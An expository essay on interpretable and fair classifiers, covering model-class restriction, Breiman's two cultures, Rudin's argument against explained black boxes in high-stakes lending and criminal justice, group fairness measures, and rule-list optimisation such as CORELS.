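# Restricting the Model Class to Match the Data-Generating Process: Interpretable and Fair Classifiers

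## Classifiers, model classes and the process behind the data

A classifier is a rule that takes facts about a case and returns a category. For example, a bank's classifier might predict whether a loan applicant will repay or default, based on their income, existing debt, years in their current job and record of late payments. The bank then uses the prediction to approve or refuse the loan. In machine learning, an algorithm selects the rule by testing candidates on the bank's past loans and keeping the one that performs best. The set of candidates is called the model class, or hypothesis class.

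One proposal for better classifiers is that the bank would limit this set of candidate rules before anyone runs the procedure, using what it knows about how its data arose: how borrowers get into difficulty, whom it lent to in the past, and how it recorded the results. The hope is that the chosen rule will then predict well, be readable to a loan officer or a refused applicant, and treat groups such as men and women fairly. A rule could meet any one of these goals without meeting the others.

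### Learning a rule from past loans

The standard definitions come from a textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), *Understanding Machine Learning*. Each past borrower is a list of inputs x with a label y, which is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if not. The training data are m such pairs. In the simplest version of the theory, a probability distribution D determines which applicants turn up, and a function f gives each of them the correct label. The bank knows neither D nor f. The error rate of a classifier h is the probability that it mislabels a new applicant drawn from D:

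L(h) = P(h(x) ≠ f(x))

The bank cannot compute this number, so it computes the training error of each candidate classifier h, which is the share of the m past borrowers that h mislabels, and picks the classifier with the lowest training error. More general versions of the theory allow two applicants with identical files to have different outcomes, in which case even the best possible classifier makes some errors.

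D and f leave out much of how real data come about. In a 2001 comment on work discussed below, the statistician David Cox wrote that an analyst first has to ask what the data mean, how the way they were collected may have biased them, how large the measurement errors are, and why some entries are missing. All of these are part of the data-generating process. In lending data, for example, applicants may overstate their income, and banks may differ on whether a payment ninety days late counts as a default. A bank also sees repayment only for the applicants it approved, so the outcomes for those it refused are missing. Guidotti and Ruggieri (2018) point out in *Assessing the Stability of Interpretable Models* that this kind of selection can change the model a method learns. This applies to decision trees and other readable models too.

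### Why every method restricts its class

Suppose the bank allows every possible rule. One such rule predicts the recorded outcome for anyone whose file exactly matches a past borrower's, and "default" for everyone else. Its training error is zero, but if half of all new applicants would repay and none matches a past borrower exactly, it is wrong about half of them. This failure is called overfitting.

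The problem affects any learning method when the training examples number fewer than half the possible inputs, by the no-free-lunch theorem in *Understanding Machine Learning*. For each method, there is some distribution on which a perfect classifier exists, but the method has at least a 1/7 probability of returning a classifier with an error rate of at least 1/8. The proof is a counting argument over 2m possible files, of which the bank has outcomes for at most m. For any file the bank has not seen, the possible labellings of the 2m files can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only on that file. Both labellings give the same training data, so the method makes the same prediction for the unseen file, and it is wrong under exactly one of them. Averaged over all labellings, the method is therefore wrong half the time on unseen files. These make up at least half the total, so the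 average error is at least 1/4, and some labelling must give an error at least that high. Such a shortage of data is realistic. Twenty yes-or-no facts about an applicant allow 1,048,576 different files, and ten thousand past loans cover fewer than one in a hundred of them.

In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) concludes that every learning algorithm needs restrictive assumptions, which lead to success in some circumstances and failure in others. He tests this against the most ambitious attempt at a universal learner, Ray Solomonoff's method of mixing the forecasts of all computable theories, and finds that the attempt fails. The core of the objection comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, one can compute a sequence made up entirely of symbols to which the predictor gave a probability of one half or less. The predictor never learns this sequence, although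 a simple program produces it.

Hard limits still face a serious objection. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) proposes keeping a very flexible class and adding a penalty, so that the method uses complicated candidates only when they are needed to fit the data. His running example uses polynomials, with a penalty on each coefficient that grows with its power of x. On three simulated problems, a fifteenth-degree polynomial with this penalty did as well as or better than both a second-degree polynomial and an unpenalised fifteenth-degree one, at every training set size. Wilson calls the penalty a soft bias, and it is still a bias because it ranks the candidates before any data arrive. A bank therefore makes assumptions whichever approach it takes, but it can decide whether they come from knowledge of lending or from its software's default settings, and whether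 they exclude candidates or only penalise them.

### Breiman's two cultures

In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman argued that his profession had far too readily accepted that a model's assumptions should describe how the data arose. He pictured nature as a black box that takes in inputs and produces responses. Users of "data models" assume what is inside the box. In lending, they might assume that a weighted sum of debt and income determines the odds of default, then estimate the weights from past loans and draw conclusions from them. Users of "algorithmic models" treat the inside as unknown and look for any function that predicts well on cases held back from training. Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians used data models and 2% used algorithmic models.

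He complained that conclusions from a data model describe the model's mechanism, and apply to nature only if the model imitates nature well. The usual checks do little to show that it does. He simulated data with seven inputs and a controlled amount of curvature, and standard goodness-of-fit tests did not reject a linear model until the curvature was extreme. Different models may also fit the same data about equally well but imply that different inputs matter.

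Breiman also held that accuracy and simplicity conflict, and he supported this by comparing decision trees with random forests. A decision tree asks a short series of yes-or-no questions and gives its answer at the end of a branch. A random forest grows a hundred or so trees, with some randomness in each, and lets them vote. He graded single trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, and forests F for interpretability and A+ for prediction. The forest had the lower error on all ten of his data sets, but the gain varied widely. The error fell from 12.4% to 3.4% in recognising letters, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% in diagnosing diabetes. He advised going for accuracy first and trying to understand the model afterwards.

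The conclusion is broader than the evidence, which compares forests only with trees grown by one program from the 1980s. Rudin (2025) replies in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that modern computers find simple models that do as well as complex ones on most noisy tabular data. Bruce Hoadley of Fair, Isaac, a company well known for credit scoring, had also disagreed with Breiman in a comment published alongside the 2001 paper. His scorecard, which gave points for each band of each input and added them up, slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights on the same data. Hoadley did not claim that this would happen on every data set, and Breiman answered that the company's method was an exception.

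### Containing the truth, or respecting a few facts

"Matching the process" can mean two quite different things. On the strong reading, the class contains the true relation between inputs and outcome, and statisticians call such a class well-specified. Suppose that the chance of default for a borrower with debt d and income w really is

1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b·d/w)))

for some fixed numbers a and b. Then the class of all formulas of this shape contains the truth, and the bank has only two numbers to estimate. If job security matters too, the truth lies outside the class, which is then misspecified, and no quantity of past loans will repair it. Breiman accepted data models where the science of the mechanism is good enough to settle everything except the parameters. Lending has no such science, and his simulation suggests that a bank with the wrong formula might well not find out from the standard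 tests.

Under the weak reading, the class only has to respect a few known facts, such as "more debt never lowers risk". If r(d, z) is the predicted risk for debt d and other inputs z, this means that r(d, z) ≤ r(d′, z) whenever d ≤ d′. Straight lines, step functions and curves that stay flat up to some threshold can all satisfy this condition. Hoadley's employer worked this way from the 1960s and 1970s. Its engineers required the credit score to fall as certain measures of late payment rose, partly because clients and the law demanded it. They claimed only that the final formula worked on test data, not that it was correct. Breiman had done something similar as a consultant. To detect chlorine in chemical compounds, he turned what chemists knew about its traces into 1,500 yes-or-no questions and used a decision-tree algorithm to select among them. The tree was right on 95% of compounds with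 chlorine and 95% of those without.

*Comment on "Statistical Modeling"* (Bonvini, Mishler and Kennedy, 2021) helps explain why the weak reading is coherent. "Model" can mean a set of probability distributions, one of which the analyst assumes is true. It can also mean a procedure that turns data into a predictor, or the predictor itself. Using a simple predictor does not commit the analyst to any claim about the true distribution. For example, a straight line can be the best linear approximation to a relation of any shape.

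A model class can satisfy a true constraint on the data-generating process and still not contain the true model. For example, a scorecard that adds separate points for debt and for job security can obey the debt rule perfectly. But if debt is dangerous only for people with insecure jobs, no such scorecard is correct, because it assigns the same points to a given level of debt regardless of job security.

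A fact about borrowers may also fail to show up in the records. If a bank gave large loans only to its safest customers, its records will show heavy debt going with few defaults. The debt rule then uses outside knowledge to correct for this, much as Hoadley's colleagues adjusted their scorecard weights for known weaknesses in their data. If the supposed fact is false, the rule forces an error into every candidate model.

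### Three claims to test

The proposal's first claim is that a model class that fits the data-generating process loses little accuracy compared with a flexible one. On the strong reading, this is nearly true by definition given enough data, because the best model in the class is the true one. On the weak reading, it depends on how much error comes from leaving good models out of the class and how much comes from choosing among models with limited data.

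The claim about readability is that people can follow the models in the class. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) defines an interpretable model as one that obeys constraints, specific to its field, that make it easier for humans to understand. Knowledge of the process does not necessarily supply such constraints. If default depended on forty interacting circumstances, nobody could read the true model, and any class that contained the truth would have to include it. Limits on size, such as "at most four questions", do help the reader, but the number four is not derived from the behaviour of borrowers. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (2025) describes such limits as cutting the hypothesis space down to a more interpretable subset.

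The remaining claim, that the models are fairer, does not follow from the other two. Rudin, Chen and colleagues maintain that bias is much easier to detect in an interpretable model than in a black box, which is a model that is too complicated to follow or that its owner keeps secret. But someone still has to act on the bias they find to make the model fairer.

The process that produced the labels may itself be unfair. Suppose the bank's files record loan officers' past decisions rather than repayment, and the officers rejected women they would have approved had they been men. If the model class contains the true process behind those labels, then the better the method learns that process, the more closely the classifier reproduces the officers' prejudice. This is label bias, a systematic gap between the recorded outcome and the one the bank should predict.

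*InfoGram and Admissible Machine Learning* (2021) aims to build models that are accurate, fair and interpretable "to the best possible extent". It reports that a decision tree of four questions matches the most complex models on a public credit-card dataset. It also quotes a practitioner who had run 40,000 different random forests in search of a fair one.

### Three measures of fairness

Dwork, Ilvento and colleagues (2020) observe in *Abstracting Fairness* that nobody can judge a loan algorithm's fairness without its context. In *Learning Optimal Fair Classification Trees*, Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2022) describe deleting the protected attribute (a characteristic, such as race or sex, whose use in decisions the law limits) as a naive approach. Other inputs can act as proxies for it. For example, a postcode may reveal race, and an employment gap may reveal sex. Measures of group fairness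 instead compare results between groups, and three of them matter most here.

- **Equal approval rates:** the bank approves the same share of applicants in each group.
- **Equal error rates:** the bank refuses the same share of each group's good payers, and approves the same share of each group's defaulters.
- **Calibration:** a given score goes with the same chance of repayment in each group.

The counts below are invented. The classifier gives each applicant one of two scores, high or low, and the bank approves the high ones.

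| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, repays | 40 | 16 |
| Approved, defaults | 10 | 4 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 10 | 16 |
| Refused, would have defaulted | 40 | 64 |
| Approval rate | 50 of 100 (50%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Good payers refused | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |
| Defaulters approved | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Good payers among high scores | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
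| Good payers among low scores | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |

The classifier is calibrated, since a high score means an 80% chance of repayment in both groups and a low score means 20%. It also makes 20 mistakes per 100 applicants in each group. Yet a good payer in group B faces a 50% risk of refusal, against 20% in group A, and the approval rates differ widely. To equalise approval rates by approving more of group B, the bank would have to accept 30 more applicants with low scores, of whom about 24 would default.

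A real bank could not fill in this table, because it never learns whether the refused applicants would have repaid. It can compute approval rates without knowing who repaid, but to measure error rates and calibration it must treat the recorded outcome as correct. If that outcome is itself biased against group B, a classifier can do well on both measures and still reproduce the bias.

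## Rudin's argument for interpretable models in high-stakes decisions

A bank that prioritizes accuracy may end up with a random forest or a neural network that nobody can follow, yet it still has to tell applicants why it refused them. A common remedy is post-hoc explanation, in which the bank fits a second, simpler model to describe what the trained black box does. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues against this remedy for loans, bail, parole, medical treatment and other decisions that can seriously harm people. She wants the bank to search only among interpretable models from the start.

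In an AIhub interview, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), Rudin accepts black boxes for advertising and for labelling pictures of dogs, where mistakes do little harm. She also accepts them for outlining organs in medical images, because a person can correct the outline.

### What makes a model interpretable

Rudin holds that no single definition of interpretability suits every field. She writes that designers usually restrict the form of an interpretable model so that it is useful to someone or respects the known structure of the field. Her examples of such structure are monotonicity (such as the rule that more debt never lowers risk), causality, additivity, the laws of physics, and "generative" constraints, which concern how the data could have arisen. For tabular data she often relies on sparsity, meaning few inputs or few rules, because people can keep only about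 seven things in mind at once.

Under the "or" in this definition, a scorecard with four inputs can qualify because a loan officer finds it useful, even if it reflects nothing about how borrowers get into trouble. A bank could also force a huge neural network to obey the debt rule, which reflects a fact about borrowers, but nobody could read the network. Rudin puts such cases on a spectrum, from models in which a reader can see how the inputs work together to models that are only lightly constrained. Knowledge of the data-generating process is therefore one route to interpretability in her account, though a model can qualify without it.

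### Five objections to explained black boxes

Rudin begins with accuracy, since few people would want a black box that predicted no better than a scorecard. She calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She reports, as in her later reply to Breiman, that simple methods often match complex ones on tabular data if the inputs are meaningful and the analyst has prepared the data well. To show how people come to believe in the conflict, she reproduces a chart from DARPA, the US military's research agency. The chart shows the supposed trade-off, but it has no numbers on its axes and isn't based on data.

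She also thinks that comparing methods on a fixed data set misses much of the benefit of interpretability. An analyst who can read a model will notice errors in the data, correct them and train again. In her work on New York's power grid, this improved accuracy more than changing the algorithm did. Published comparisons may also mislead, because journals prefer large gains, which tempts researchers to tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with. Papers that promote interpretable methods should be treated with the same suspicion.

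Much of Rudin's argument rests on her own experience. She has worked on many high-stakes problems in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, and writes that she has yet to find one that needs a black box. This is better evidence about those fields than about others. She also argues that when many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be interpretable, which is a reason to expect the same in other fields. Breiman called the existence of many such models the Rashomon effect, and Rudin and her colleagues have since built proofs on it.

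The objection critics quote most often is that explanations are unfaithful to the black box. If an explanation reproduced the black box perfectly, it would be the same function, and the bank could use it instead of the black box. An explanation simple enough to be useful must therefore be wrong for some inputs. If it agrees with the black box on 90% of applicants, it is wrong about the other 10%, and a refused applicant cannot tell which group she is in.

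Even a second model that matches every prediction of the first may not explain it, because the two may use different inputs. Rudin imagines a model that predicts arrest from age and criminal record. Both are correlated with race in her data, so a second model could imitate the predictions quite well with a rule based on race. A defendant would then hear that the first model predicts his arrest because he is black, although race is not one of its inputs. Rudin believes that journalists at ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use. She would rather call such imitations "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

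An explanation can also be correct but leave out too much. Rudin's example is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a neural network. For one photograph of a husky, the map for the label "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". A viewer learns which parts of the image the network used but not how it used them. Rudin adds that researchers who print only the map for the correct label give readers false confidence. A bank's explanation is similarly incomplete when it tells an applicant that "income and debt" mattered without saying which was too high or too low, or by how much.

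A judge may also have information that the model lacks, for example that a crime was much worse than the formal charge suggests. If she can see how the score is calculated, she can check whether it already counts the seriousness of the crime and adjust her decision. With a black box she has to guess, and she may count the same fact twice or not at all. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this.

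Her remaining objection concerns clerical error. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries for each person. Suppose that each entry has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The probability that a form with 130 entries has no mistakes is

0.99^130 ≈ 0.27

so about 73% of forms contain at least one, and the average form contains 1.3. With three entries, only about 3% of forms would contain a mistake. Two people with identical histories can then receive different decisions because somebody mistyped a number, which Rudin treats as a kind of procedural unfairness.

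Not every typing error changes a score enough to change a decision, however, and this problem comes from the length of the form. It would be just as bad for a public formula with 130 inputs, and much smaller for a random forest with five. Rudin infers from the documentation of COMPAS, for example, that it would be an interpretable model if its owner published it. Her calculation supports sparsity, and it counts against black boxes only to the extent that they tend to use more inputs.

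### The obstacles and two proposed rules

Rudin considers commercial incentives the hardest obstacle to remove. A company that charges for each prediction would lose its income if customers could calculate the predictions themselves, and she notes that a public model of three rules predicts about as well as COMPAS. Simple models are also easy to copy, so a company that depends on secrecy has a reason to make its model complicated. The company also doesn't bear the harm when a wrong score leads to extra years in prison for someone else. Rudin also cites BreezoMeter, whose proprietary air-quality model Google used during the California wildfires of 2018. The model rated the air as good while people reported ash on their cars, and outsiders could not find out why.

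Companies defend secrecy by saying that people would game a public score. Rudin answers that a well-designed score should be hard for people to improve without becoming better borrowers. Others suggest that the bank could keep its model secret and give each applicant a counterfactual explanation, such as "you would have qualified with $1,000 less debt". But several different changes might have been enough, and the bank does not know which would be easiest for a given applicant. One would find it easier to save money and another to find a better-paid job, and applicants may not know which is easier for them until they have tried.

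Interpretable models also take effort to build. Someone with knowledge of the field has to decide what interpretability means there, and the computer then has to solve a hard problem. For models made of rules, Rudin writes the problem as finding the model that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (size of the model)

Size could be the number of rules in a list. If λ is 0.01, the method adds a rule only if it reduces the training error by at least one percentage point. Even a scorecard that gives each of 20 inputs a whole number of points between −10 and 10 has 21^20, or about 3 × 10^26, possible versions. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying to build a scorecard by hand. Rudin's group has written algorithms that avoid checking every candidate, and one found the best rule list for a set of Florida criminal records in under a minute.

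Rudin proposes two rules that a government could adopt. The stronger one would forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. Selling a black box could then count as false advertising. A developer could receive a lump sum to make up for lost profits and release the model to the public. Rudin concedes that companies might withdraw from useful work if governments applied this rule too broadly. The weaker rule would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. They would therefore have to try those methods, and the public could judge whether the extra accuracy justified using a black box.

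Both proposals are limited by how hard it can be to find an accurate interpretable model. A company that fails to find one has not shown that none exists, and a company that wants to keep its black box has little reason to look hard. The stronger rule also depends on what counts as the same performance. INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), a report of a keynote Rudin gave in April, describes her work on predicting breast cancer from mammograms. Her team discovered that an established black box relied on differences between the left and right breast, and built a much simpler model around that signal. The simpler model did "nearly as well", so her own rule, read strictly, would let a hospital keep the black box.

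Guillaud (2026), in *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable*, quotes the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril, who thinks lawmakers could require interpretable models, at least where they perform as well as black boxes. Like Rudin, he sees the problem as commercial, because nobody will pay for a short list of conditions that anyone can apply in their head.

### Prediction without a model of the process

In her 2025 essay on Breiman, Rudin separates predicting an outcome from finding out how it comes about, and she sees no need for one model to do both. This complicates the impression her argument may have given so far, that a bank should build its knowledge of borrowers into its model. Past crimes, for example, help predict future crimes, but in her view they do not cause them. A model that uses them is only predictive, and she thinks a causal model would make no sense there. She had already written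 in an appendix to the 2018 paper that using such models involves no assumption about how outcomes arise.

For causal questions she prefers methods that do not depend on any single fitted model, such as matching. Suppose a bank wants to know whether a budgeting course helps borrowers repay. It finds borrowers whose records are almost identical except that some took the course, and compares how many in each group repaid. Anyone can inspect the matched borrowers and object to a bad match. Another method from her laboratory resamples the data many times, finds many good models each time, and records how much each model depends on each input. This gives a range of values for an input's importance instead of the single value one model would give.

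Breiman's worry about wrong formulas does not apply to these methods, but they still need assumptions. If the borrowers who signed up for the course were more determined to repay, and nothing in the files records determination, matching will overstate the course's effect.

Rudin's position is also hard to cite in support of matching the model class to the data-generating process. She expects accurate, readable models to exist because many different models fit equally well. But if they do, no one can tell from the data which of them is true, and this was Breiman's complaint against data models. A bank cannot use the abundance of good models to justify its scorecard and then present the scorecard as a description of why people default. Rudin avoids this mistake by explicitly declining, in the 2018 paper, to argue that nature is simple.

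Her argument does fit the weaker idea that a model should respect a few known facts. In the 2026 keynote that INFORMS reported, she proposed that algorithms should return all the sufficiently good models, so that users can keep only those that satisfy a fairness requirement or a monotonicity rule. Knowledge of borrowers then helps the bank choose among models that fit the data about equally well. The survey by Rudin and colleagues lists models that can incorporate physics and other "generative or causal constraints" as one of ten technical challenges for the field. Reading interpretable models can also correct people's knowledge, as in the power grid work, where it exposed false assumptions about how the data were generated.

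Rudin's answer to the worry about gaming requires more than good prediction. Suppose a public score rewards a long credit history. Applicants can lengthen their history by keeping an old card open, without becoming any more likely to repay. Publishing the score does no harm only if the inputs that applicants can change affect repayment, and the bank needs causal knowledge to tell whether they do.

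The essay also limits her claim about accuracy to "noisy" problems, where two people with identical records can have different outcomes. Rudin agrees that very complex networks dominate tasks without this noise, such as recognising a chair in a photograph, where the chair is either there or not. In the AIhub interview, she says nobody yet knows how to make large language models interpretable, or even what "interpretable" would mean for them.

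Rudin also defines simple models broadly, as those that fit on an index card or a sheet of paper. These include optimised decision trees and generalized additive models (GAMs), which add up one curve per input, so a reader can plot each curve and see that input's effect. She often finds linear formulas too crude. If a linear formula includes age, the predicted risk of reoffending has to change by the same amount with every year of life, whereas she would want the risk to fall with age and then level off.

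### When transparency costs too much

In *Unpacking the Black Box*, the economists Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) test the case for simple models by studying a regulator and a lender whose interests differ. The lender wants the most accurate credit score. The regulator also cares about something else, such as the gap between minority and majority applicants, and cannot read a complicated model. The regulator can allow only linear formulas with a few inputs, which it can control completely, or it can allow a black box, summarise the predictions with a linear formula in a few inputs, and dictate the coefficients of that summary.

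Under the second policy, the lender obeys the dictated coefficients and otherwise keeps the score it prefers. Let f_L be the lender's ideal score and f_R the regulator's. Write miss(h) for the mean squared error that remains when the best linear formula in the chosen inputs approximates a function h. If both policies use the same inputs, the regulator does better with the supervised black box exactly when

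miss(f_L − f_R) < miss(f_R)

The right-hand side is the loss from allowing only simple models, which is the part of the regulator's ideal score that a simple formula cannot express. The left-hand side is the loss from allowing the black box. The regulator can choose coefficients that remove the part of the disagreement that is linear in the chosen inputs, but not the rest. A ban on complex models is therefore right when the disagreement between the two parties is large and hard to summarise, or when simple models lose little.

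Blattner and colleagues give the example of a home-equity credit line, a loan secured on the borrower's house. Having one suggests that a borrower is safe in good times but risky in a downturn. A regulator who worries about downturns wants the credit line to count against the borrower, while the lender wants to use its average effect. The lender can treat the credit line as it likes if the summary of the model covers only past defaults, but including the credit line in the summary removes this disagreement. Blattner and colleagues conclude that a regulator should summarize the inputs where its interests conflict with the lender's, even if other inputs describe the model better overall.

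They then tried both policies on about 300,000 credit files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012, keeping a fifth of the files for testing. The complex model had 518 inputs and used boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees. The simple model was a linear regression with five inputs. The simulated lender approved everyone with a predicted chance of repayment of at least 85%. In the table, the approval gap is the majority's approval rate minus the minority's, and a lower mean squared error means better predictions.

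| Policy in Blattner and colleagues | Approval gap (percentage points) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Black box, no regulation | 4.55 | 0.0934 |
| Black box, general summary | 0.87 | 0.1025 |
| Black box, summary aimed at group differences | 0.04 | 0.1031 |
| Simple model, lender's choice | 1.79 | 0.1103 |
| Simple model, regulator's choice | 1.00 | 0.1142 |

The two supervised black boxes beat both simple models on each measure. The simple models also leave a gap in approval rates between the groups, so making the score readable did not by itself make the rates equal.

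This reply to Rudin is weaker than it looks. A linear regression with five inputs is the kind of model she calls too simple, and a GAM or an optimised tree might have closed much of the difference. Her stronger rule would not have banned the black box here anyway, since it applies only where an interpretable model does equally well. Blattner and colleagues likewise say in their abstract that the case for complexity holds when complex algorithms perform sufficiently better than simple ones. The two sides largely agree on what to do when a complex model is more accurate, but they disagree about how often that happens.

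They also give the regulator different concerns. The regulator in the model considers only averages over many borrowers, not whether an applicant can contest her refusal or whether a clerk mistyped her income. Also, everyone in the sample had already obtained a card, so the approval gap among them may differ from the gap among all applicants.

### Can an unfaithful explanation still help?

Philosophers have questioned whether an explanation needs to reproduce a model's calculations. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, point out that people rely on doctors' accounts of their own judgments, even though these accounts often don't match the mental processes behind the judgments. Scientists also learn from idealised models they know to be false. If an explanation helps a doctor predict how a system's output would change with a different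 input, she understands something about the system, even if the explanation gets the internal steps wrong.

Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists working with an AI system found lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when they also saw highlighted regions of the X-ray. The radiologists became more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Hatherley and colleagues admit that other studies found the opposite, including one where explanations worsened the combined performance of people and AI. They ask for more research into when explanations help.

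This is a good answer to the claim that unfaithful explanations are worthless, but it does not address Rudin's main point. The study compared radiologists who had explanations with radiologists who had an unexplained black box, while Rudin wants to know whether either would beat an interpretable model. The example also comes from medical imaging, where an equally accurate interpretable model is harder to find than in lending.

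*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) comes closer to the comparison Rudin asks for. It turns explanations into predictors and measures their AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. The black box scored 0.917 and a GAM scored 0.900. A predictor built from SHAP, a popular method that divides each prediction into contributions from the inputs, scored 0.895. The paper concludes that an accurate black box with explanations performs well, since a bank would keep the black box's extra accuracy and the explanations would convey nearly as much as the GAM.

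The same numbers also give Rudin's argument some support. The explanation leaves out whatever makes the black box better than the GAM, so a person who reads the explanation learns slightly less about the task than a person who reads the GAM. The paper also acknowledges that an unfaithful explanation could score well for the wrong reasons, and that its numbers do not show whether people can audit or contest a decision.

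*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) is more cautious. It treats an explanation of a single prediction as a limited tool that researchers should validate by experiment, much as scientists learned to manage the biases of human experts. That seems reasonable in a laboratory, where everyone wants the explanation to be right, but a lender facing a refused applicant may prefer one that is hard to challenge. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that many different explanations usually fit the same prediction, so a company can pick the one that suits it without anybody noticing. It concludes that a society that does not want companies to have this discretion must forbid black boxes and favour interpretable or otherwise constrained models. Blattner and colleagues' scheme is less exposed to this problem because the regulator chooses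 the summary.

Critics have argued that some models their designers call interpretable also give unfaithful explanations. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) gives the example of attention, a mechanism in neural networks that assigns a weight to each part of the input. Researchers first read these weights as explanations, but later studies found that they were often unfaithful. This criticism does not apply to a list of three rules, because a reader can work out the prediction by hand.

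For images, Rudin proposes neural networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training photographs, such as a typical sparrow's head. These comparisons determine the answer, and she reports roughly the same accuracy as the original networks. But the network also learns what counts as similar, so a viewer who sees two matching heads may not know what the network found alike in them.

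### Interpretable but secret

Rudin has since tried to address the commercial obstacle. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, note that lenders will not use a model that competitors can easily copy. Faithful explanations make copying easier because each one reveals how the model treats a whole group of applicants. A competitor could submit invented applications, collect the explanations and train a close imitation. Zhong and colleagues fear that companies will stay with black boxes and unfaithful explanations unless they can protect their models from copying.

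Zhong and colleagues' method works for models made of rules, where the bank refuses anyone who meets all the conditions of at least one rule. They call an explanation faithful if it includes every condition of a rule that the applicant met, even if it adds other conditions that are true of the applicant. Suppose the rule is "income below $5,000". The bank may tell a refused applicant of 19 that it refuses people aged 20 or under with an income below $5,000. This is true, but it hides that the bank also refuses everyone older with an income below $5,000. The method chooses the extra conditions so that the explanation covers as few people in the data as possible. In tests with three strategies for copying a model, they found that the method protected the model effectively.

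The definition is logically sound. The bank could split its rule into one for people aged 20 or under and one for everyone else without changing any of the model's decisions. But the applicant would reasonably, though wrongly, conclude that she will qualify when she turns 21. The bank would add a notice that other reasons for refusal may exist, which is accurate but does not make clear that her age made no difference.

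This is close to Rudin's 2018 objection to black-box explanations that leave out too much. Her definition of a black box includes any secret model, however simple, so the bank's rule list is a black box to the people the bank refuses, even though its staff can interpret it.

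## How knowledge of the process becomes a constraint on the model

A loan officer may know that late payments are a bad sign, or that branch staff won't fill in a forty-question form. A learning method can use this knowledge only after someone has written it as a condition on the candidate models. The five main kinds of condition are sparsity, whole-number points, additivity, monotonicity and causal structure. The first two mostly reflect what a reader can handle, while the other three are assumptions about how the outcome comes about and may be false.

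### Excluding models and penalising them

Rudin and colleagues write the whole family as one problem. From a class F, the method picks the model f that minimises

(average loss on the training data) + C × (penalty on f), subject to a constraint on f

The loss measures how bad the predictions are, for example by counting mistakes. The constraint at the end is hard, so it excludes every model that violates it. The penalty is soft, so a penalized model can still be chosen if it fits the data well enough. C sets how much the penalty counts.

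Suppose a bank requires that more debt never lower an applicant's predicted risk. If this rule is a hard constraint, the final model obeys it regardless of the past loan data. If it is a soft constraint, predicted risk can fall as debt rises when this improves the fit by more than the penalty for breaking the rule. A hard constraint is therefore appropriate when the bank is sure the rule is true or has promised customers to follow it, and a soft constraint is appropriate when the bank only suspects the rule is true.

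*Rule Generation for Classification* (Lumadjeng, Röber and colleagues, 2021) combines penalties on rules with a fairness constraint in one model. The model gives each if-then rule a weight and classifies each case by a weighted vote. Each rule also has a penalty, which might be its number of conditions, to discourage long rules without forbidding them. The fairness constraint sets a hard limit on differences between groups. Because the weights need not be whole numbers, the problem is a linear programme, which computers solve quickly even for large data sets. The method starts with a few rules and adds new ones only when they would improve the objective.

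### Sparsity and exact search

A rule list is a series of if-then rules that the bank tries in order. Rudin minimises its score R, which is the share of training cases misclassified plus λ for each rule, with λ again set to 0.01. Finding the list with the lowest R is hard because 100 possible conditions can form about nine billion ordered lists of five.

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) presents CORELS, an algorithm that finds the best rule list without trying them all. CORELS produced the three-rule model of rearrest that Rudin compares with COMPAS. It starts from an empty list and adds one rule at a time, keeping track of the best complete list so far. Suppose that list has three rules and misclassifies 22% of borrowers, so R = 0.22 + 0.03 = 0.25. Suppose also that a certain pair of rules, placed at the start of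 a list, already misclassifies 24% of all borrowers. Later rules cannot correct these mistakes, because the first rule that fits a borrower determines the prediction. Every list that begins with this pair must therefore score at least 0.24 + 0.02 = 0.26, which is worse than 0.25, so the algorithm discards all of them at once.

Further shortcuts follow from λ. A list with no rules, which gives everyone the more common label, is wrong at most half the time, so it scores at most 0.5. At λ = 0.01, a list of more than 50 rules would score more than that from its penalty alone, so a soft penalty can exclude models as firmly as a hard limit. Each rule must also classify at least 1% of the cases, because deleting one that classifies fewer would reduce the penalty by more than it could increase the error. Finally, when several partial lists contain the same rules in different orders, the algorithm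 keeps only the best order. Angelino and colleagues report that they could not solve most problems of reasonable size without this last step. With it, CORELS usually found the best list within seconds and proved it was the best within about ten minutes, on problems with hundreds of candidate rules and thousands of cases.

Rudin points out that when an ordinary method returns a poor model, nobody can tell whether the constraints were too tight or the search missed a better model. A proof of optimality rules out a missed model, at least for the training data and the conditions supplied. If the bank supplies "income below $20,000" and "income below $40,000" when the risk really changes at $30,000, even the best list will be poor.

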